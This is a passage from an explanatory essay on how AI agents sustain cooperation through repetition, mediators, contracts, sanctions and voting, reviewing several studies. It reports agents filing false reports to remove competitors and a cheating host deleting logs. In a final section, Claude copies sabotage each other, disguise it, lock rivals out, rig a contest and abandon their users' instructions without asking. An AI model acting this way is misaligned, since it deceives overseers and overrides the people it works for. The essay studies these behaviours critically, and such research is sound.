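Neither agent pays if both cooperate. Once the contract is in force, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, which makes the contract in one respect stronger than the mediator's plan. But both agents have to sign it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each agent can commit to on its own won't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

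Contracts also require someone to observe who defected and collect the payment. The agents' payoffs must be transferable, as money usually is. An heirloom, by contrast, may matter to its owner but be worth little to the agent that receives it as compensation.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can read each other's code before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each principal submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither principal gains by submitting a different one.

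The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the principal who deviated gets at most 1. However, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that CliqueBot would defect even against a program that behaves identically but is written differently.

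DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects, so no program can exploit it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first.

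The explanation comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let S be the statement "both copies cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, so S is true. This reasoning can be turned into a proof that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, the existence of such a proof implies that S is provable. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the copies find a proof in time.

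Because real agents rarely see each other's complete code, Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation agents could sustain in equilibrium and the cooperation that evolved.

Language models are fairly good at reading strategies written as code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Agents also wrote programs to play against each other. In a simulation of how the population would evolve in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population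 of agents told to avoid deception was stable, and so was a population of agents told to deceive whenever it helped.

Those agents submitted short Python programs. A language-model agent that acts directly is much harder to read, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which its developer may keep secret. Even with a short program, each principal needs assurance that the code it read is the code that will run.

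### Why these devices do not choose the norm

All these devices can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. For repeated games, this result is called the *folk theorem*, which *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) credits to James Friedman (1971). *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) states that "all feasible and individually rational payoff profiles" are attainable in equilibrium if the future matters enough. A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and a payoff is *individually rational* if an agent could not guarantee itself more on its own.

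In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. Suppose the rule is that both agents cooperate for two rounds, and in every third round the first agent defects while the second still cooperates. The first agent averages 2.33 and the second 1.33, so the second is exploited but still does better than if both always defected. If the agents enforce the rule with grim trigger and the chance of another round is at least about 0.83, neither gains by breaking it. A mirror-image rule favours the second agent in the same way. Equal cooperation and universal defection are also equilibria.

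Repetition has therefore turned a social dilemma into a bargaining problem. It also doesn't help with games that were already bargaining problems. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always playing B, always playing S and alternating between them are all equilibria of the repeated game. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls it a weak point of the folk theorem that it doesn't specify which outcome agents will reach, and *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) notes that there may be infinitely many candidates.

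Assuming a penalty for complicated strategies could narrow the choice, but it can also undermine cooperation. An agent that never needs to punish can increase its payoff by dropping its ability to punish, and its partner can then safely defect. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, one condition that Ariel Rubinstein proposed for games with such a penalty rules out lasting mutual cooperation while still allowing mutual defection.

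The other devices allow just as wide a range of outcomes. For example, a contract could make the second agent pay the first 0.9 whenever both cooperate. Their payoffs would then be 2.9 and 1.1, and both would still prefer this to having no contract. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation with full higher-order information, mediators and contracts can each sustain, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every agent prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. They add that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with partners that ignore its record, by delegating alone, or by signing a contract that the others reject.

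### Testing the devices on language models

In theory, the four devices are equally capable of sustaining cooperation. *CoopEval* tests whether language models can use them in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games.

In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 with a price of 4 yields 6, so each seller has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the *public goods game*, three agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.

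The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two settings, with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times in each game, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8 and the models had access to the last three rounds. This should be enough to sustain cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, even if the punishment lasts only three rounds.

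The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when all defect and 100% is the payoff when all cooperate.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, higher-order | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, first-order | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
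| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

With no device, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. The newer models without reasoning defected too, though earlier studies had suggested that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The same models often cooperated once a device made it worthwhile. They mostly explained their choices by referring to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play.

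Repetition worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had anything to punish. With three players, an agent also can't retaliate against one free rider without hurting the other contributor.

Reputation did worst, and in ways the theory doesn't predict. Higher-order information should make cooperation easier to sustain, but it lowered the average from 32% to 23%. The models cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the models saw fewer past rounds, and also when another round was less likely. Long histories may be hard for models to use. *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise reports that longer recall weakens language-model agents' intent to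 cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues let each model interpret the records in its own way. Agents that all used the standing rule might do much better, since they would all interpret a past defection the same way.

### How the agents chose a mediator or a contract

Each model first proposed its own mediator or contract. A proposed mediator specified which move to play for each possible number of delegating agents, and a proposed contract specified a payment for each move. The models then held an approval vote, in which each could approve any number of proposals. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

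Most of the proposals were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. For contracts, 94% of those proposed in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma ensured that no agent could do better by defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models proposed such a contract only 50–67% of the time. But the group needs only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time.

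Contracts did better than mediators partly because they required less reasoning from the agents. Once a good contract was in force, cooperating was clearly the best move. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so was in their interest.

The vote was easy, however, because universal cooperation gives every agent the same payoff in all four games. The models had to find a design that worked, but they didn't have to settle whom it should favour. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, each agent might approve only its favourite rule, and the random tie-break would then choose either rule with equal probability. *CoopEval* doesn't test whether models would accept that result or keep bargaining.

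Even here, some contracts distributed the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets if nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets if everyone contributes. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

### Evolutionary pressure

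People who use agents can switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, in which a model's share of the population grows if the model earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. They started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps.

With no device, the pressure removed what little cooperation there was, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and under mediation and contracts it reached 100%. Models such as GPT-4o, which used the devices badly, lost ground to models that used them well. (The researchers didn't run this test for reputation, because the models there were already playing in mixed groups.)

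These figures are encouraging because self-interest pushed the population toward cooperation, but the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models. No one could train a new model to find weaknesses in the mediators or to propose contracts that only look fair. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work. The devices also cost nothing and worked perfectly, with accurate records, mediators that followed their plans and payments that always arrived.

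### Contracts in plain language

A later experiment relaxes the assumption of perfect enforcement. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with red chips but no blue ones, and the other has the reverse. The agents can promise to provide chips for each other's moves, but the promises aren't binding. Across six models, agents failed to provide 32% of the promised chips, either by choice or because they had run out. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

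When the agents could first negotiate a contract that a program then enforced, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted move by move, were less reliable. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both agents reached the goal 79% of the time with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The agents promised about as much in both kinds of contract, usually slightly less than they needed, but they more often treated an ordinary-language contract as a reason to refuse further trades.

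Power mattered less than a theory of self-interest would suggest. On some boards, one agent could finish alone while the other depended on its help. Program-enforced contracts about who covers which squares raised the weaker agent's reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. In 49% of these contracts, both agents agreed to cover the same number of squares. When the agents instead negotiated over points to hand over at the finish, only one agent was due to receive any on 39% of boards, and for the Qwen models this happened on 74% of the unequal boards. The same agents therefore agreed to quite different divisions depending on what the experimenters allowed them to trade.

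## Does enforcement still work when agents abuse it?

The contracts and mediators in *CoopEval* worked perfectly and cost nothing. On most platforms, somebody has to notice a breach and respond to it, which takes time or money. If one of 20 agents breaks a rule, any of the other 19 could penalise it. All of them would benefit if it then behaved better, but only the agent that acts spends the time or money. Each would rather leave the job to somebody else, and if all of them do, the breach goes unpunished. Punishment therefore adds a *second-order* social dilemma to the original one.

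Axelrod (1986) simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. In his game, an agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the 19 others loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the defection, and any agent that sees it can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. An agent's *boldness* is the highest risk of being seen at which it will still defect, and its *vengefulness* is how likely it is to punish a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the highest scorers get an extra copy in the next generation and the lowest scorers disappear.

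Punishing others lowers an agent's own score, so vengeful agents tend to be outcompeted by agents that never punish. Once vengefulness is rare, bold agents score higher by defecting, and the norm against defecting collapses. Axelrod's five runs ended in three different ways. But Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, and the norm almost always collapsed.

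### Punishing agents that don't punish

Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm about enforcing norms. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it can be punished, in which case it loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. The norm held in all five of Axelrod's runs, which lasted 100 generations each. Galan and Izquierdo also found that it held after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed when they ran the simulation for longer.

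The metanorm fails because it at first deters almost all the defections that other agents are likely to see. Suppose every agent punishes every defection it sees, and each sees a particular defection with probability s. Defecting puts an agent 4 points ahead of the others, because it gains 3 and they each lose 1. Punishment then takes an average of 19 × 9 × s points from the defector and 2s from each of the others, so the defector falls back by 169s. Defecting is therefore an advantage only if s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Hardly anybody sees the few defections that remain, so hardly anybody notices when an agent fails to punish one. Vengefulness can then decline without penalty until boldness is an advantage again.

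This reasoning implies, oddly, that the norm becomes more stable when the gain from defecting rises from 3 to 10. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this in simulations, where the norm survived in almost every run. With the higher gain, agents benefit from defecting at any s up to 11/169, or 6.5%, so they see enough breaches to notice who isn't punishing them.

The metanorm also depends on seemingly minor details of the model. In a single round, an agent could gain at most 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. The norm quickly collapsed when Galan and Izquierdo divided the penalty for not punishing, and the punisher's loss from imposing it, by ten. It also collapsed quickly under another reasonable way of choosing which agents to copy. The metanorm has its own free-rider problem too, because punishing non-punishers reduces the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod used a single trait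 for the willingness to punish defectors and the willingness to punish non-punishers. When the two are separate, evolution minimises the willingness to punish non-punishers, according to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*.

Halpern, Kash and Logan instead pay agents to monitor each other. Their mechanism funds these payments by charging fees for the platform's services in the platform's own currency. Fines would be an unreliable source because agents may be able to leave and return under new identities. In some cases the mechanism achieves perfect monitoring, and no agent breaks a norm in equilibrium.

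### Language models as punishers

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents take a simulated test. Cheating added about 30 points to an average score of 50, and everyone learned who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The researchers told the agents how bold and vengeful to be. In two of ten runs with very bold and vengeful agents, almost all of them cheated, and they punished those who punished cheating, on the grounds that such punishment disrupted order. In two other runs, one cheater retaliated on behalf of another.

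Horiguchi and colleagues call this behaviour a kind of metanorm, but it protected the cheats. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showing that punishment can support almost any behaviour that enough agents want to defend.

Other trials suggest that models use punishment differently. In one that Anagnou and Salge review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher when it could punish, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that it lost resources. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group that could sanction its members and one that could not. Reasoning models often avoided the sanctioning group and contributed little, while some non-reasoning models joined it and cooperated.

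Agents may also be reluctant to write punishment into their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) reports 30 simulations in which six agents proposed rules and voted on them. The agents never proposed paying to punish each other. They preferred rules such as a minimum contribution, or a 5% penalty for low contributions with no method of enforcement. But a search program outside the group produced rules for a public goods game that told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish anyone who did not. These rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own.

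In a later version of the game, the shared pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half. Punishment under the search program's rules still made agents contribute, even though contributing was now harmful. Those rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules.

### Agents that file false reports

On many platforms, users only report breaches, and the platform decides what to do. Ye and Steinhardt tested this arrangement in three simulated environments where agents compete. In one, marketing agents try to win the votes of 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake with 3,000 fish, which replenish themselves unless the companies take too many. The norms come from real policies and prohibit, for example, deceptive advertising, harmful answers and unsustainable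 fishing.

Half of the agents in each environment were compliant and half were not. In one version, the non-compliant agents were models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code. This training was unrelated to the three environments, and nobody told these agents to misuse reports. In other versions, the researchers instructed the non-compliant agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or explicit directions to use reports against other agents.

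The simplest enforcement rule removes any agent that another agent reports. With the specially trained agents, this rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments. Non-compliant agents filed many false reports, and some wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. Ye and Steinhardt got similar results with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. The number of competing agents made no clear difference.

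In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports, and the rule removed violators faster than it removed compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. A marketing agent benefits when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. A fishing company benefits most from the removal of a company that overfishes, because overfishing reduces everyone's future catch. But when the researchers told non-compliant agents to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the companies within three rounds.

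### Scoring the reporters

The platform can check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small, cheap language model read the accused agent's recent actions, and removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. This helped in nearly every setting, but an agent that filed a false report faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. Removing agents whose reports fail the check prevents these repeated attempts, but it also removes honest agents that make a single mistake.

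The most consistent mechanism gives each agent a reliability score:

score = (2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + penalty).

A new agent has a score of 2/3. Its first false report adds 3 to the penalty, its second adds another 6, its third another 9, and so on. If the agent has filed no accurate reports, one false report lowers its score to 2/6, or 1/3, and a second lowers it to 2/12, or 1/6. The platform uses the scores as follows:

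1. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused.
2. When the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused. A report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a lower score needs others to report the same target.
3. If the model finds a clear violation, the platform removes the accused.
4. The platform updates the scores of all the agents whose reports contributed, and resets the total to zero.

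A false report never removes the agent that files it. It only makes that agent's later reports count for less.

Because the penalty rises, agents cannot indefinitely offset false reports with accurate ones. The table shows how many accurate reports an agent needs to keep its score at or above 2/3.

| False reports | If each adds 1 to the penalty | If each adds 3 | If they add 3, 6, 9 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
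| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports, with the accurate ones first, could include 100 false reports under the mildest penalty, 42 if each adds 3, and 9 under the rising penalty.

When both removed the same share of violators, the best mechanism removed half as large a share of compliant agents as the simple rule did. The next table summarizes how well each mechanism distinguished violators from compliant agents over a run. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

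| Non-compliant agents | Environment | Remove anyone reported | Check reports | Also remove false reporters | Rising penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained | Marketing | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| Specially trained | Chatbots | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 2.39 |
| Specially trained | Fishery | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 4.47 |
| Told to win at all costs | Marketing | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
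| Told to win at all costs | Chatbots | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.93 |
| Told to win at all costs | Fishery | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.91 |

Rising penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and non-compliant agent. Removing false reporters did best when agents had explicit instructions to abuse reports, but did worse than chance with the specially trained chatbots. A platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would be safer with rising penalties.

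These figures are somewhat uncertain because the model that determined which agents had broken the norms missed some violations. Some "false" reports were probably accurate. The calculation about 300 reports also covers only one agent at a time, and several agents coordinating their reports might do more damage. An agent that can open a new account can avoid the penalty even more easily, because the new account starts with a score of 2/3.

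### Refusing an action or punishing it afterward

A platform can also make a forbidden action impossible. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared prevention with punishment in 79 runs, and registered their plans in advance. Two of the three designed the CoordX protocol that the study tested, and all three designed its system of rules, so they had an interest in the result. They published their code and data and reported every run. All the agents were Grok models, which they chose as a worst case because a Grok population had been extremely violent in an earlier simulation, Emergence World.

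The study rebuilt that simulation as a town where ten agents live for two or three simulated days and take one turn an hour. They have 39 tools, four of which let them commit crimes: assault, intimidation, theft and arson.

To prevent crimes, the system made every action a signed entry in a shared record and checked each entry against a rule before it took effect. A rule that refused all four crimes blocked 124 attempts over eight runs, and no crime occurred. The design guaranteed this result, provided the software worked. The agents' response to partial limits was less obvious in advance. In one run with a fixed allowance for each crime, they used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to assault. Signing actions without refusing or punishing any of them made no meaningful difference.

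Under punishment, crimes took effect, but victims and witnesses could report them. In one version, reports relied on witnesses and succeeded about as often as police investigations in the Australian state of New South Wales. In the other, the platform looked up the crime in the signed record. At first, agents could report only at the police station, and they reported 54 of 527 crimes. Once they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes (39 of 118 with the signed record and 50 of 154 with witnesses). The signed record proved 36 of the 39 reports (92%), compared with 21 of the 50 (42%) for witnesses.

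The sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one turn (one hour). An agent called Anchor, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

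The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record, compared with 28 in the witness version. But with the signed record, they were told in their prompts that a reported crime was "always proven", while in the witness version they were told only that it "may be proven". Being told that proof was certain may have deterred them more than the record did.

The experiment is weak evidence that sanctions cannot deter AI agents, because the expected penalty for a crime was smaller than the gain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. To outweigh the gain, the penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed roughly 240 points with the record and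 500 with witnesses. Even then, Anchor might have continued, because it was instructed to value conflict.

A sanction can deter an agent only if it affects something the agent acts as if it values. Anagnou and Salge add that language-model agents may apologise and promise to change without acting differently, so researchers should measure their actions. Removing an agent, as Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms do, works regardless of its motives, because a removed agent cannot break the platform's rules.

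### When the enforcer cheats

So far every platform has been run honestly. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which also hosted the platform. The host refused crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. No crime occurred when the host was honest.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and filed false reports against agents of the other two organisations. Its agents committed 71 crimes over five runs. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its own false reports, each of which led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

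The agents did little to protect themselves. The two honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, though the rules allowed it.

With the shared record, every organisation kept a copy and checked actions for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused agent's found the crime in their records. The dishonest organisation attempted the same cheats, but no crime took effect and none of its 55 false reports succeeded.

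That protection follows from the approval rule, and the study tested only one dishonest organisation, which followed a fixed plan and enforced the rules honestly against the other two. But if every organisation must approve a rival's actions, any of them could block lawful actions, which might be as profitable as theft in a market. The study didn't test this kind of abuse or collusion between organisations.

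### Breaches that need judgement

Prevention works for rules that a program can apply with certainty. CoordX rules can depend on which tool an agent uses, what it uses the tool on, and what has happened earlier in the record. In Alice and Bob's repository, such a rule could stop either agent from editing a file that the other has reserved. It could not reliably enforce "security fixes go first", because somebody would have to judge whether an edit is a security fix.

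The same is true of most of the norms in Ye and Steinhardt's environments. A platform can block an agent from posting, but whether a post is deceptive depends on its meaning. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could still insult or mislead each other using permitted actions, and they didn't measure how often this happened. A shared record can prove who posted a message and when. It is less useful for judging whether the message was deceptive, because organisations with identical records can still disagree, and each has a reason to favour its own agents.

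Blocking can also prevent useful work. The four tools that the CoordX rule blocked had no purpose except crime, and the researchers didn't measure how much broader rules might hinder honest agents. They cite CaMeL, a system that restricts an agent to protect it from hostile instructions. The agent completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it.

Punishment suits breaches that require judgement, as long as the platform can correct its mistakes. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that sanctions need institutions to make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Permanently removing an agent because of a small model's verdict is hard to reconcile with that standard. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or limits on how often an agent can act. These would do less harm to a wrongly punished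 agent but would also deter less.

Punishment also leaves room for justified breaches. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that sanctions some disobedient agents but also records their breaches as a sign that the rule may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but ignores their breaches when considering reforms. Suppose Alice's agent finds that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a file that Bob's agent has reserved. If the platform blocks the edit, the flaw stays open until Bob's agent releases the file. If the platform only punishes such edits, Alice's agent can fix the flaw and accept the penalty, and the record gives Alice and Bob a reason to add an exception for emergencies.

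## Can the agents choose their own rules?

Agents could also agree on rules among themselves. They often know more about their tasks than a designer does, and they may be more willing to keep rules they helped choose. But they first need a procedure for choosing, and they may disagree about that too. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the first agent might propose tossing a fair coin, while the second might propose adopting whichever rule is better for the worse-off agent, which is S. They would then need another procedure to choose between these two, and they would have to agree on that one as well.

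### Voting rules that survive a vote

One way to stop this regress is to find a procedure that the agents would not vote to replace. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) treats a constitution as a voting rule for ordinary decisions plus a possibly different rule for changing the constitution. It calls a constitution *self-stable* if the society would not change it under its own rules.

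If the agents use the same voting rule to change their other rules and to change the voting rule itself, there may be no stable choice. Suppose Alice's, Bob's and Carol's agents must decide how many of their three votes it takes to change anything in their repository's rules. Alice's and Bob's agents want one vote to be enough, Carol's wants two, and all of them think three is too many. If one vote is enough, Carol's agent can raise the requirement to two by itself. If two votes are needed, the other two agents can lower it to one. If three are needed, all three agree to lower it.

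A separate amendment rule solves this. If changing the requirement takes all three votes, a requirement of one vote and a requirement of two votes are both stable, because at least one agent always objects to a change. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable constitution always exists. But stability doesn't make a constitution fair. In the example, whichever requirement the agents start with stays in force, so they still have a reason to fight over the starting point.

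### Who sets the agenda

The order of votes can matter as much as the voting rule. In the earlier three-agent cycle, B beats S, S beats F and F beats B. Suppose the agents vote between two of these norms, then between the winner and the third. If they vote honestly, the third norm always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

An agent that controls proposals has power even without a cycle. Take the agents that wanted limits of 2, 5 and 20 automatic requests a second, and suppose each judges a limit by its distance from its favourite. No requests are allowed until a majority agrees on a limit. If anyone can propose amendments, the median, 5, beats every alternative. But if only the agent that wants 20 can make a proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it, that agent can get a limit of 9 passed. The agent that wants 5 will vote for it because 9 is closer to 5 than 0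 is.

Agenda power can also arise by accident. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played six or seven characters, such as a libertarian and a pragmatist, who made proposals, debated them and voted. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order of their file names, so an expert on digital rights always proposed first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, compared with about 15% for most of the others.

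### How many agents must agree?

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) asks which voting rule a self-interested person would want before knowing what the group will vote on. *External costs* are those that other people's decisions impose on a person who would have decided otherwise. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort the person spends on reaching agreement. Requiring more votes lowers external costs but raises decision-making costs, so the best rule is the one with the lowest total.

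The table gives illustrative figures for a group of five agents. In the last column, reaching agreement costs half as much.

| Votes needed | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total | Total with cheaper agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A simple majority is best at first, and unanimity is best once agents can reach agreement more easily. Buchanan and Tullock point out that if only the effort of making decisions mattered, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. The best rule also depends on the subject. Agents might let any one of them rename a file but require four votes to expel a member, because an expulsion harms those who oppose it far more than a new file name does.

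AI agents can exchange proposals in seconds, but that doesn't guarantee they will quickly reach unanimous agreement. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and that the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Requiring unanimity also lets any agent use its veto to hold out for better terms, even when communication is fast.

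### Three copies with three instructions

Agents may also meet without any procedure in place. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by giving three copies of one Claude model access to the same Python program and telling each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, sometimes disguising what they did. Anthropic classified an episode's ending as *force* if one agent locked the others out, *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and a *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. Some episodes never settled.

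With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens unresolved for each model. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. In many successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

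The agents were less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent first locked the others out, then later restored their access and agreed to a truce. By then it could have imposed its own language, so the others depended on its goodwill. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other. Agents from different developers might find a truce harder to reach.

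### A contest designed by a contestant

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing the program's performance in each language, with the winner taking over the codebase. This is a rule for choosing a rule, and it avoided further sabotage. But the agent responsible for the Rust version had proposed a performance test expecting that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to appear to be seeking a favourable measure.

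The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions. A speed test is objective in that everyone can check the result, but it isn't neutral, because someone has to decide that speed is what matters. If a user had asked for TypeScript because the team already knew it, the relevant test would have been how easily that team could maintain the program.

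Conceding may still have been better for the losing users than endless sabotage, which would have left nobody with a working program. But the agents could also have stopped and asked the three users, who could have explained their reasons, paid for a second version or accepted the tournament themselves. In most cases an agent can safely agree to a pause on its principal's behalf, but the principal may never have authorised it to abandon the task.

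### Choosing rules by choosing a group

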